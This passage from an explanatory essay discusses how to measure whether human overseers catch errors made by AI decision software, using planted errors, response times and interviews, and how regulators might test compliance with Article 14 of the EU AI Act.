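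To estimate the hit rate, the assessor needs outputs that are known to be wrong. An ordinary sample of 100 drafts would contain only about five, so it helps to plant errors. But a test with 20 planted errors gives only a rough estimate. If the handler catches 16, her true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58 to 92 per cent. The test also doesn't measure false alarms unless it includes drafts that look odd but are correct. And staff who know about the test may become more suspicious of every draft, which raises both their hit rate and their false-alarm rate.

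Planted errors should resemble the software's real mistakes. The hiring company could take a recording of a strong applicant, add noise until the score drops, and see whether the manager notices. It would have to use invented applicants or remove the false scores before anyone acted on them. In air traffic control, such a test is safe only in a simulator, where controllers may be more alert than at the end of a quiet shift.

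Response times are most useful for showing that a review cannot have happened. If a file takes two minutes to read and the handler signs after nine seconds, she has not read it. If she signs after two minutes, she may still not have read it, because she could have been on the telephone with the file open. Comparing her times on wrong and correct drafts helps. If she slows down on the wrong ones, she has probably noticed something, even if she signs them. If she doesn't, she may be inattentive, or so experienced that she spots mistakes at a glance, and only her hit rate can show which.

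Interviews can reveal what the logs omit, such as a manager who frowns at overrides or a workaround that staff use. They are also an easy way to find diffused responsibility. An assessor can separately ask the hiring manager, the technician and the compliance officer who would stop the software if it mistreated Polish speakers. If each names somebody else, the company has the problem that Gaube and colleagues describe. Interviews are much weaker evidence of how well people detect errors. The online participants in Green and Chen's experiment could not judge their own accuracy, and employees have more reason than they did to give a flattering account.

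In their report on the Dagstuhl seminar, Langer and colleagues recommend combining figures with interviews. They list further things to measure, including overseers' knowledge and mental workload, the time taken to resolve a problem, and the AI's performance with and without oversight. That comparison should probably come first. If oversight makes no difference to the results, the other figures can help explain why but can't make up for it.

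### Testing for legal compliance

A regulator has a harder job than an employer, because it must apply the same test to many workplaces and defend the result. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to check whether a company meets Article 14. An auditor could use a checklist that covers, for example, whether overseers have had training, whether someone has told them about automation bias, and whether there is a stop button. Or researchers could watch overseers at work for a set time and measure whether they detect bad outputs and override them correctly.

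Checklists are cheap and apply the same standard to every company, but the claims handler could pass every item on one and still double the number of errors. No checklist can be complete, because there is always another detail to add, such as how long a shift may last. Tests of actual performance avoid this problem but require people who know how to run experiments. Their results may not apply at another bank, or after a software update or a change of staff. Small companies would find the tests especially hard to afford.

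Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with tests, for instance by running a test when the checklist gives no clear result. That trigger seems wrong because it would miss the most worrying companies, those that clearly pass the checklist but whose overseers catch no errors. It would be better to require a small test from everyone who uses a high-risk system, perhaps with 20 planted errors and 20 odd but correct cases, and a larger one from those who do badly. So few cases cannot distinguish a good overseer from a fairly good one, but they would expose one who approves everything.

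Both methods need a standard, and in 2025 the standards bodies were still writing theirs. Langer and colleagues warn that without one, virtually any arrangement could count as compliant, and a company could claim afterwards that whatever it had done was the best possible option. This would be harder if companies had to write down before the test how many errors they expected their overseers to catch and how many correct outputs they expected the overseers to wrongly change.

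Someone also has to choose the pass mark, and the lawyers at the Dagstuhl seminar concluded that legal criteria alone cannot determine how much oversight is sufficient. A modest minimum would be that the overseer reduces harm to the people the system affects. The claims handler fails if all errors count equally, but passes if the regulator decides that missing a wrong draft is three times as bad as overriding a correct one. The regulator would therefore have to publish that ratio along with the pass mark.
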